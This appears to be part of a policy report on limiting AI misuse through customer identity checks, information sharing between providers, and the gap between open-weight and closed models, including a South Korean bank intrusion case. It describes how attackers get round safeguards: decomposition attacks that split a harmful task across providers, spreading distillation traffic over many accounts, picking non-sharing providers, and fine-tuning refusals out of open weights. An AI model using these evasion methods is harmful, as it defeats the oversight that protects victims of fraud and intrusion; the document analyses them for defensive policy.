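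The supplier also has to learn about the data centre's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the centre's KYC checks, including whether companies from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own its customers. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule also covers computing power that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary.

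Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers data-centre customers who train or provide models for restricted companies. This is the closest the rule comes to covering model access. But the checks concern where a company's parent has its headquarters, so they wouldn't affect a fraudster in Ohio. The threshold is also far above what a small attacker needs. Eight H100 chips would provide about 1% of it, and someone who sends fragments of a task to a model provider doesn't need to rent any chips.

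Congress may go further. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach that act and two others to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), which still had to pass.

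### Rules for sellers of model access

The recent federal proposals would require much less of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese copying campaigns prompted several bills in Congress, but these bills would mostly punish the people behind the accounts.

The main House bill is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Senate's version is the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. A third bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have a federal standards agency develop voluntary guidance against distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). The GUARD Act is instead meant to protect children who use chatbots.

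| Bill | Progress | Main effect | Would providers have to identify customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Through a House committee in April 2026 | A public list of foreign attackers, with possible sanctions | No |
| BLADE Act | Introduced in the Senate in August 2026 | A similar list, with mandatory sanctions that the president can waive | No |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Introduced in the House in October 2026 | Voluntary standards | No |
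| GUARD Act | Through a Senate committee in spring 2026 | Age checks for chatbot users | They would have to establish the user's age |

The House committee approved the model theft bill 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so support for acting against distillation is broad. But the bill relies heavily on the provider's own rules. One way to commit a "model extraction attack" under the bill is to get around the identity checks that a model's owner has set up, but the bill doesn't require owners to set up any.

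Both the House and Senate bills also target resellers. They define a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign business that knowingly provides accounts to customers whom the model's owner excludes because of their location. Many of China's transfer stations fit this definition well. The US government could put such businesses on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, and freeze any property they have in the United States.

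These provisions have gaps. An American reseller doesn't meet the definition because it isn't foreign. A foreign reseller may also escape the penalties if it is based in, say, Singapore and has no parent in a listed country, since both bills penalize "persons" or "entities" of concern. A "model extraction attack" means using one model to build or improve another, so the term doesn't cover someone who combines three answers into malware.

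Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill's aim but wants it changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

The GUARD Act comes closest to a general identity requirement. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026), chatbot users would have to provide a government document, a face scan or financial records, and the definition of a chatbot includes customer-support systems. But the requirement is meant to establish age, and an age check alone doesn't show which accounts belong to the same person.

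US federal law doesn't appear to impose a general duty to identify the users of AI models. US states, the EU, the UK and China may have their own requirements, so a provider that sells in several of these places may face different duties in each.

### Three hard cases for a uniform rule

A US know-your-customer law could require every company that sells access to a capable model to identify its direct customers and their owners, monitor requests, keep records for five years and report suspicions. Such a law would help against someone who opens three accounts at one provider in the same name, but it would work less well against an intermediary, a foreign provider or a verified customer who acts in bad faith.

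A provider's direct customer might be an intermediary, such as a reseller with thousands of customers of its own. The provider could know the reseller well without knowing anything about the person sending the fragments. Lawmakers could make the intermediary check its own customers, as the Commerce Department proposed for foreign resellers of cloud services in 2024. Or they could make the provider ask about the intermediary's customers, as suppliers must now do with foreign data centres.

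Both approaches could work with an honest app company, although a student might then have to show a passport to get help with homework. They would do little about a reseller that already lies to the provider about its identity. The penalties in the distillation bills would work better against such a reseller, but only if it has property in the United States or needs American goods.

A foreign provider may not have to follow the rule. If its model is as good as the American ones, an attacker can use it for the whole task. If its model is weaker, the rule still makes it somewhat harder to get help with the steps that only American models can do, but the American providers may see only part of the task.

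In banking, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, partly addresses this problem. It publishes a list of countries with poor safeguards and tells its members to apply extra checks to customers from them. Being listed hurts a country because its banks need foreign banks to move money across borders. An AI provider doesn't need its competitors' cooperation to answer a prompt, so a similar list would put much less pressure on it.

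Restrictions on chip sales could provide some of that pressure. Egan and Heim mention a suggestion by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, that the United States should sell its most advanced chips only to buyers who agree to minimum standards. Customer checks could be one of those standards. The pressure would depend on foreign providers continuing to need American chips.

The third case is a customer with a genuine passport, a real company and a plausible reason for asking. KYC checks would accept this person, as they should on the evidence available. The Cato Institute describes two people who enter the same prompt to map a network's exposed services, one testing a rural hospital system's defences and the other working for a ransomware gang. If the provider asks what they are doing, the criminal will give the same explanation as the tester. The institute concludes that KYC rules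 would "filter for candor, more so than criminality".

A criminal can lie about their purpose when they sign up, but the lie could still be useful later. If investigators traced an attack to the account, they would have the false statement as well as a name and a record of the requests, though none of this would help the provider stop the attack.

### Should governments require it?

People can avoid voluntary checks by switching to a less careful provider with a capable model. The platform for virologists and Zhipu both turned to other models when Claude's safeguards hindered them. Requiring all providers to check their customers would make it harder to find a capable provider with no checks, and careful providers would lose fewer customers to careless ones. Egan and Heim similarly note that the safety commitments leading AI companies announced in 2023 were unenforceable and probably wouldn't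 affect the rest of the industry. But they argue for checks on large buyers of computing power, which doesn't automatically justify checks on everyone who uses a model.

The Cato Institute doubts that the banking system is worth copying. It cites figures for a single year in which the US reporting rules cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), or about one for every 100,000 reports. The comparison is too harsh because it leaves out investigations by other agencies and any crimes that the rules deterred. But the volume of reports is a problem. In 1994 Congress ordered a cut of at least 30% in cash reports, and in 2001 it found that their number was again interfering with law enforcement.

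An AI version could produce even less useful reports. The institute points out that "cyber-related activity" might include anything from breaking into systems to installing routine updates, and a provider that feared penalties would report every doubtful case. Better detectors would only partly solve this, because even TwinGate's low false positive rate would produce many mistaken reports at a large provider.

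Privacy objections are harder to answer for model access than for computing power. A cloud company can count hours of chip time without reading anything, but a model provider that monitors requests has to analyse what its customers write. The Cato Institute warns that attackers could learn from stored logs of these requests which companies have security weaknesses and where. Identity records also carry risks. Geudens describes how criminals bribed overseas support staff at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and obtained images of customers' identity documents.

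A law could reduce these risks by limiting what providers collect and how long they keep it. Geudens, who opposes know-your-customer rules for AI, acknowledges that neither American nor European banking law always requires a selfie or passport scan. A legislature could also accept one-per-person credentials in place of names, though investigators might then be unable to find the person behind an account.

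The Cato Institute also argues that people would ask fewer legitimate questions if they knew the government might read them. Security researchers and journalists often need to know how an attack works, and some might move to foreign or open-weight models that no American provider can monitor. If that happened, the rule would also reduce what providers can see. Nobody seems to have measured how many would leave.

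The rules could also burden small firms. A start-up may be unable to afford a compliance department as large AI companies can, and the institute fears that enforcers would pursue start-ups because foreign criminals are harder to reach. To limit the burden, Egan and Heim proposed setting the threshold so high that only a few large customers and cloud companies would have to comply. For model access, a legislature could similarly exempt providers of less capable models. This would protect many small firms, but attackers could still use the exempt models.

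A know-your-customer rule could also exempt customers who use a model only lightly. Such a rule would be poor at catching decomposition attacks, which may need only a few answers, and it might not catch bulk copying either. Suppose providers had to identify anyone who had more than 1,000 exchanges with a model. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of such copying in February 2026 made 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. They could have kept every account under the threshold by spreading the exchanges evenly.

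A threshold based on what a model can do avoids this problem. The Cato Institute accepts KYC checks when a company gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. OpenAI and Anthropic already check customers who want their more powerful cybersecurity tools, so a law with such a threshold would mainly affect providers that don't. Most people's ordinary use of AI would remain exempt, but so would an attacker's requests if the fragments of the task needed no special access.

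## What can providers learn by sharing information?

Under know-your-customer rules, each provider would learn more about its own customers but nothing about their requests to other companies. If someone sends requests A and B to one provider and C to another, neither provider can see the whole task unless they exchange information.

### What one provider could tell another

| What the first provider shares | Example | What the second provider learns |
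|---|---|---|
| Technical indicators | An IP address or an unusual traffic pattern | One of its accounts may have the same operator, if the attacker reused the same setup |
| Identifiers of banned customers | An email address or company registration number | One of its customers lost an account elsewhere |
| A description of a campaign | "Someone is collecting A, B and C separately" | C matters, but any of the customers who ask for it could be the attacker |
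| The content of requests | A and B, with the answers | What the customer already has, if it can tell which customer this is |

Technical indicators are most useful against large operations that run many accounts in the same way. A person with two ordinary subscriptions may leave no distinctive traces, and a whole university can share one IP address.

An identifier, such as a banned email address, lets a second provider find a matching account but not see why it is suspicious. If the account has only made request C, it looks like an ordinary customer's. With a description of the campaign instead, the provider knows that C is important, but many harmless users may have asked for C too, like the matched controls in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

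Sharing the content of requests reveals the most but is also the most intrusive. The providers may not need to exchange whole logs. The first could send a customer's email address and ask whether that customer has requested C, and the second could answer yes or no. To ask that question, the first provider would have to work out from A and B that C was the missing piece.

### Why sharing bans starts too late

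Suppose a fraudster gets A and B from the first provider, then carelessly asks it for the finished product. The provider bans the account and shares its email address. The second provider finds a customer with the same address, reads that customer's history and refuses to answer C. Here, sharing the ban stops the attack if the warning arrives before the second provider answers C.

A more careful fraudster never asks for the finished product. The first provider sees two innocent requests and the second sees one, so neither bans the fraudster and there is no ban to share.

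Hypothetically, if each of two providers becomes suspicious of 5% of such attackers, and their judgements are independent, at least one of them is suspicious in 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of cases. Sharing bans can improve the response only in those cases, because neither provider is suspicious in the other 90.25%.

Formal incident reports have the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes reports, which follow an event that meets set criteria, from the continuous exchange of warnings and lessons. Two sets of harmless-looking requests wouldn't meet any sensible criteria for an incident.

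### What AI companies share now

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit that leading AI companies founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives jailbreaks as an example of a weakness, and includes potential threat actors and technical indicators among the threats.

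Before the agreement, the Forum had also tried briefings on its members' publications. For instance, when Anthropic described several jailbreaks and OpenAI released threat reports, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

The agreement lets recipients use the information only for safety and security. They can use it to profile threat actors, improve systems that detect misuse, and test or repair their safeguards. That should make companies more willing to share, since a competitor isn't supposed to use a warning to improve its products or win customers.

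A year into the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for *dual-use* prompts, which have both harmless and harmful uses. This could help defend against decomposition attacks, whose fragments are often dual-use. But a provider with better guidance on how to answer C still wouldn't know that the same customer got answers to A and B elsewhere.

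The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but it gives no figures for warnings, accounts or attacks stopped. It also hasn't said whether information about "potential threat actors" includes the names or email addresses of individual customers. The agreement focuses on dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it might not cover ordinary fraud split between two members' services.

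Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. All three had published information about Chinese companies using their services for distillation, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The cooperation seems to have been more limited than the headline suggests. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a June hearing that competition law had made the Forum cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members hadn't discussed how to counter it (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). This fits with Bloomberg's report if the companies were exchanging signs of distillation without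 planning a joint response.

Some cloud companies are already partly involved in this system, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members of the Forum and also sell access to other developers' models. Anthropic said in its February 2026 disclosure that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. But none of these companies has said publicly that it compares the histories of customers who use both a cloud platform and another provider.

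### What governments and AI institutes do

The US government has promised to help AI companies counter distillation. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported that the White House promised in an April memo to promote wider information sharing among American developers. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, the government would also warn companies about foreign copying and allow them to coordinate against it. A warning from an intelligence agency could give a provider its first reason to look at an account. But the agency would already have to know about the attacker, which is more likely if the attacker is a foreign AI company than if it is someone splitting up one small task.

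Many developers also have voluntary channels to the government, including one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US body that tests advanced models. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) recommends strengthening these channels instead of building new ones, and calls for clear rules about when the public could demand to see information that companies had shared voluntarily.

A government institute could in principle collect suspicious identifiers from every provider and look for matches. Neither CAISI nor the UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests models, appears to do this. The institute would need expertise in investigating customers as well as testing models, and companies would be giving a government body information about what people ask an AI.

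At the June hearing, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that systems for storing and analysing data can serve more than one purpose. He was talking about government monitoring of critical infrastructure, but the warning applies at least as well to a central database of suspicious AI users.

Meserole also recommended that channels carry meaningful, actionable information, not just more information. This makes sense for jailbreaks and known attackers, because many weak warnings would make the useful ones harder to find. But attackers split tasks into fragments so that each one gives only a weak warning, and a channel that followed this recommendation would probably leave them out.

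### What banks and child-safety teams do

Banks face a similar problem when someone launders money through several of them. Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets US financial institutions share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, and protects them from being sued for it if they follow the rules. Each institution has to register with FinCEN, as thousands have, renew the registration every year, check that the other institution has registered too, and keep the information secure.

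Suppose one bank sees a customer receive several odd payments and send the money on to a second bank. The first bank can ask the second what happened next without first proving a crime, and together they may be able to follow the money. But the first bank knows whom to ask because it can see where the money went. A prompt doesn't show which other providers a customer uses, so a provider that became suspicious of A and B would have to ask every other provider about the customer.

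Lantern is a program through which companies share information about people who abuse children across several online services. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in November 2023 because an abuser may find a child on one service and then move the conversation to another. Companies share *signals*, such as email addresses, usernames, keywords, and digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A company that receives a signal treats it as a lead and investigates under its own rules.

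In an early trial, the file-storage company Mega shared links it had removed for breaking its child-safety rules. Meta investigated them and removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. According to the Tech Coalition's yearly reports, companies had shared about 768,000 signals by the end of 2023 and taken action against about 31,000 accounts. In 2024, they shared another 296,000 signals and took action against roughly 100,000 accounts. These totals suggest that companies use the signals, but they don't show how many signals were wrong or how many accounts the companies would have found without them.

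| | Section 314(b) | Lantern | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Registered US financial institutions | Technology companies that join | Six AI and technology companies |
| What prompts sharing | Suspected money laundering or terrorist financing | A breach of child-safety rules | A weakness, threat or dangerous capability |
| Special protection from lawsuits | Yes, with conditions | No | No |
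| Published scale | Thousands of registered institutions | More than a million signals by the end of 2024 | No figures |

Lantern is probably the better example for AI providers to follow, since its members, like AI providers, look for people who move between services without leaving a payment trail. But a link to abuse images is strong evidence by itself, and the company that receives it can usually confirm the abuse. A request for A might be part of an attack or a homework question, and a second provider can't tell which by looking at A again.

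### Matching customers without exchanging lists

Providers may not want to give competitors their customer lists. *Private set intersection* lets two companies find the identifiers that appear on both lists without showing each other the rest.

One version works because raising a number to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same result as 5 and then 3. In a small example, each provider turns its customers' email addresses into numbers using the same public method. The first provider's secret is 3 and the second's is 5. Each raises its own numbers to the power of its secret, divides the results by 23 and keeps the remainders. They then swap these lists, and each does the same to the other's numbers.

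| Step | First provider's customers | Second provider's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses as numbers | 2, 3, 13 | 3, 6, 9 |
| After the owner's secret | 8, 4, 12 | 13, 2, 8 |
| After the other provider's secret | 16, 12, 18 | 12, 8, 6 |

Only 12 appears in both finished lists. The 8s in the middle row don't count, because the providers have applied different secrets at that stage. If each provider returns the other's numbers in the order it received them, the first provider can tell that the match is its second customer, and the second provider can tell that it is its first. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secrets from the lists.

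Exchanging scrambled identifiers would be less safe than private matching, because there are few enough possible phone numbers that a competitor could scramble them all the same way and see which results were on the list. Private matching prevents this, but a dishonest company could still add guessed identifiers to its own list to find out whether the other provider has those customers. So the two companies would need to limit how many identifiers they could check.

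They would also have to choose which lists to match. Comparing two ban lists finds only people whom both providers have already caught. Comparing one provider's suspects with the other's full customer list is more useful, but one provider must already suspect someone. Comparing two full customer lists doesn't require a suspect, but it would find everyone who uses both services, nearly all of them harmless. The providers would then have to combine those people's requests and look for attacks, and they would face the same false alarms as a single provider.

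The method also fails when the identifiers differ. Someone who signs up with a work address at one provider and a personal address at the other produces two unrelated numbers. Matching phone numbers and payment cards as well would catch some of these people, but an attacker with a separate identity for each provider could avoid every match. Matching government document numbers would be harder to evade, though most customers never show one.

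### Competition law

Rival companies can break competition law by exchanging information, for example if they use it to fix prices or divide up customers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes US officials who doubt that AI companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any leading AI developer with concerns. A former head of the division argued that competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security.

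The officials' best precedent is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the two federal competition agencies concluded that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to cause problems. The statement concerned technical information such as attack signatures and defensive measures, not sensitive business information about prices, costs or customers, so it seems to cover technical indicators better than lists of customers. Private matching could help, because the companies would learn only about the customers they had in common.

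Reassurance from officials also doesn't prevent private lawsuits. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a September case accusing the four companies of agreeing to slow AI development. Sharing a suspected attacker's email address is very different, but the case may make company lawyers more cautious about any contact between rivals.

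Some members of Congress want a clearer rule. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposes an exemption for companies that share information about serious AI security risks. It covers chemical, biological and offensive cyber weapons, as well as distillation that benefits certain foreign countries. To use the exemption, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists a bipartisan bill on the same subject, introduced in the House in July.

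Under Latta's text, the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit boycotts. An agreement among the largest providers to ban the same customer might look like a boycott, so it would be safer for each provider to receive the warning and decide for itself, as Lantern's members do.

### Privacy and deleted records

Privacy law makes some of this information harder to share. In the EU, a company needs a legal basis to pass on a customer's personal data. Preventing fraud can be one, but the company has to weigh it against the customer's rights. Sharing one suspect's email address is easier to justify than sharing the histories of everyone who uses two services.

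In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally prevents the companies it covers from disclosing what their customers write, with exceptions such as consent. It is less strict about other customer records when the recipient isn't a government body. How far the act applies to AI chat services is unsettled. If it does, providers could exchange identifiers more easily than requests, but they would need the requests to detect a split task.

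Sharing also depends on both providers still having their records. Suppose the second provider answers request C on 1 March and deletes its record of it after 30 days. If the first provider becomes suspicious on 15 April and sends a warning, the second can find the account but not the request. If the customer has zero data retention, the second provider might have no record of the request even an hour later.

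Keeping records longer would help, but it would also put more harmless customers' requests at risk of a leak. A provider could instead ask others to preserve one suspect's records while it investigates. This would better protect everyone else's privacy, but it couldn't recover anything already deleted.

### Wrongful bans that spread

When providers act on each other's bans, they also spread each other's mistakes. Suppose that five providers each wrongly ban one honest customer in 1,000, independently of one another. An honest customer who uses all five has about a 0.5% chance of losing at least one account. If every provider automatically copied the others' bans, that customer would have the same 0.5% chance of losing all five accounts.

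Sharing bans can also make weak evidence look strong. If a second provider bans a customer only because the first did, the first may take the new ban as confirmation of its own. Anyone who later checks the records may not realise that both bans rest on a single judgement. Warnings should therefore identify the company that made the original decision and include its reasons, and that company should tell the others if it reverses the ban.

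The customer may not know any of this. Someone banned by the second provider can explain every request they made there and still lose the appeal, because the ban was based on a mistake made elsewhere. Requiring a provider to find its own evidence before banning anyone would prevent many of these cases. But it would also protect some attackers, because a customer who sent the second provider only C may have left no evidence there.

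### Providers that don't take part

An attacker can choose providers that don't share information with one another. Suppose ten providers have equally useful models and six of them share warnings with each other. Only 15 of the 45 possible pairs of providers would then share warnings. An attacker who picked two providers at random would avoid those pairs two-thirds of the time, and one who knew which providers shared warnings could avoid them every time.

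The Forum plans to try sharing information with AI companies that aren't members. This would close some of the gaps, but each new participant could leak a warning, misuse customer data or tip off the suspect. Some companies, such as one that other members suspect of copying their models, shouldn't receive certain warnings.

Sharing account information also does little to stop companies from buying other people's conversations with a model, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that this practice is harder to stop than direct copying. The sellers may be real customers with a single account each, so providers would learn nothing about the buyer by matching the sellers' accounts.

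## What remains when part of the work runs on an open-weight model?

Providers can compare only the requests they receive, and no provider receives the requests a person sends to a model on their own computer. How much of a harmful task a person can run this way depends on what open-weight models can do, and they are improving quickly.

### Who can still see the work

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine downloads its parameters once, and after that the prompts and answers stay on the machine. The developer has no account to ban and no log to search, and it can't take the file back. If the developer discovers a dangerous weakness, it can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

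An open-weight model comes with whatever safety training its developer gave it, but anyone who downloads the weights can change them. Further training can remove most refusals while leaving the model's abilities largely intact, and people share copies already altered this way. Classifiers that run alongside a model don't help either, because the user can leave them out.

Many open-weight models are too large for a home computer, though. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max comes in versions with 27 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises a September 2026 analysis by the research firm RedMonk. If each parameter is compressed to half a byte, which is common, the small version needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good gaming graphics card. The large one needs about 1,200 gigabytes, or at least fifteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes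 each. RedMonk also considers it unrealistic to run Moonshot's Kimi K3 locally.

People who want to use a model of that size usually have to rent chips or use a *host*, a company that runs open-weight models on its servers and sells access. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

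| Where the model runs | Who can read the requests | Who can cut off the user | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the developer's servers | The developer | The developer | Look for another model |
| Open-weight model at a host | The host | The host | Use the same model at another host |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | Normally only the user | The cloud company, which sees chip hours | Rent chips elsewhere |
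| Open-weight model on the user's machine | Only the user | Nobody | Carry on |

A host can do everything that a closed model's developer does with accounts, including keeping histories, running monitors and checking identities. But its bans do less to stop an attacker, who can find exactly the same model elsewhere, perhaps at a host that checks less. Anthropic's bans are more effective because only Anthropic and its partners sell its models. Hosts can therefore help control misuse, but only weakly unless most of them apply similar rules.

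### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a length of time. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and look up when a closed model first scored as high.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch's newer estimate for cyber is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), and the best open-weight model on its cyber index was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The latest general comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), found on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

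| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months for the closer of the two models |

These numbers don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because they come from different tests. Cloutier and colleagues warn against measuring every generation of models with the same benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects what people found difficult when they made it. Two models that score nearly full marks on an old test look equal even if one is much better at harder work.

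The gap also varies by task. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot has now released, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. But on Vals Index v2, a more practical test of agents, RedMonk found that Claude Opus 5 ranked first and the earlier Kimi K3 tenth. The gap for a particular harmful task may therefore differ from four or six months.

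For an attacker with an ordinary computer, the gap is longer than any of these figures, because the highest-scoring open-weight models may not run on it. But the figures compare what models can do, and a closed model will refuse some users some of those tasks. A stranger who openly asks Astra to hack something will probably be refused, so an older model that refuses nothing may be more useful to them. Decomposition attacks matter because they can get some of the help that the closed model would otherwise refuse to give.

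### Three periods for one task

Any given harmful task can pass through three periods, depending on what the attacker's local model can do.

In the *out-of-reach period*, the local model fails even with a hosted model's answers, as Llama 2 13B nearly always did when Jones and colleagues paired it with Claude 3 Opus. In the *assisted period*, the local model succeeds with those answers but not without them. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was at this stage on Brown and colleagues' security exercises. It could solve some of them, but only with GPT-5.2's help. In the *independent period*, the local model succeeds alone. Qwen3-235B seems to have reached this stage on Brown and colleagues' biology questions, because GPT-5's answers didn't improve its score.

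Account controls matter most in the assisted period, when the attacker depends on answers that a provider can withhold. In the out-of-reach period, splitting the task fails anyway, though a provider still has to stop anyone who tries to have its model do the whole task. In the independent period, the attacker doesn't need the provider.

Suppose a hosted model first becomes able to do the hard part of a task on 1 January, and the attacker's local model can already do the rest. If open-weight models are six months behind on this task, one of them will be able to do the hard part around 1 July. That model may be too large for the attacker's computer, and a smaller version that works as well may take another five months. The assisted period then lasts eleven months for an attacker who has only that computer, but six months for one who can use the large model through a host that doesn't monitor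 its customers.

The boundaries between periods are blurred in practice because success rates rise gradually, and different tasks reach each period at different times. Writing a convincing scam email probably entered the independent period some time ago, while the hardest intrusions may still be out of reach. Each new hosted model can also bring more tasks into the assisted period, so account controls don't become useless all at once, but the tasks they can usefully restrict change over time.

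### The South Korean bank intrusions

A recent series of intrusions gives some idea of how attackers already use open-weight models. From late September to early October 2026, someone stole customer data from several South Korean financial companies. The American security firm CrowdStrike found settings and session histories from the attacker's AI tools in folders the attacker had left open on the internet, and published a report on 7 October.

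The main tool was ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program for automated *penetration testing*, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* explains that ARTEX isn't a model and has to connect to one. CrowdStrike named three models:

| Model | Open weights? | What the attacker used it for |
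|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | The main model behind ARTEX |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | Some of the Claude Code sessions |
| Grok 4.6 | No | Some of the Claude Code sessions |

It's uncertain whether Claude belongs in this table, because people can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, as this attacker did. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) points out that it's unclear which model answered in the remaining sessions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* says the attacker used Claude and asked it for help finding places to sell the stolen data. That may be right, but CrowdStrike's description of the models isn't enough to confirm it.

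The attacker also doesn't appear to have run the main model locally. According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a proxy or reseller. At least one other business therefore probably handled the requests and could in principle have monitored them or closed the account. Nobody has said publicly whether it tried.

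None of the reports suggests that this was a decomposition attack. The attacker's files included a Chinese-language prompt that told a model how to carry out penetration testing. The prompt described the work fairly openly, although a legitimate tester might write the same thing. The attacker may have combined several models for their price or abilities rather than to hide anything.

The thefts were still serious. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers and Yegaram Savings Bank 40,000. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports 119 at KB Kookmin and 89 at Hana. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said the attacker's abilities were not particularly sophisticated but had proved effective.

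The systems that the attacker reportedly breached included a service where brokers check on loans and another that lets employees work from their phones. Neither is a bank's core system, so breaching them doesn't show that open-weight models can now steal money from a bank. Clubic's *Il utilisait l'IA pour pirater des banques* notes that the files don't establish how much of the work ran without human direction, and nobody has published what Grok contributed. Still, the case suggests that some intrusions into weakly defended services have entered the independent period, or are close to it, at least for someone who can use a hosted open-weight model.

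ARTEX's developer stopped distributing it after the attacks, but downloaded copies still work, and modified versions in English and Korean remain available. An open-weight model would be just as hard to withdraw.

Stricter identity checks at OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't have affected the main model, which neither company sells. Only the business that supplied it could have checked the attacker's identity. But Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, a personal newsletter, goes too far in arguing that identity checks for AI users would have added nothing, because the attacker wasn't hiding and the open folders gave him away. Police linked 28 IP addresses to the attacks and found that most were used to hide the attacker's tracks. The personal details in the folders are also inconsistent, and the man CrowdStrike identified reportedly says that someone stole his identity.

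There is less evidence of attackers running models on their own machines. The South Korean security firm Genians has found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has used or experimented with local models. Investigators normally discover such use only by obtaining an attacker's files or computers, so the public record probably understates it.

### Are account controls pointless, then?

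Account controls burden honest customers with identity checks, mistaken refusals and stored records. If an open-weight model will offer the same help within three to seven months, attackers can wait for it and use it without an account, while everyone else is still subject to the controls. This argument against account controls is largely right for tasks that open-weight models can already do.

It is weaker for new capabilities, because a delay gives defenders time. If a new hosted model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, its developer can give defenders access first, so they can fix some of the flaws before a similar open-weight model appears. As long as the gap stays at six months, unassisted attackers stay six months behind with every new generation of models.

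A six-month delay is useful only if people use it to improve defenses. A software company may fix a flaw in days, but a bank might take a year to install the fix. Developing and distributing a new vaccine would usually take longer than six months.

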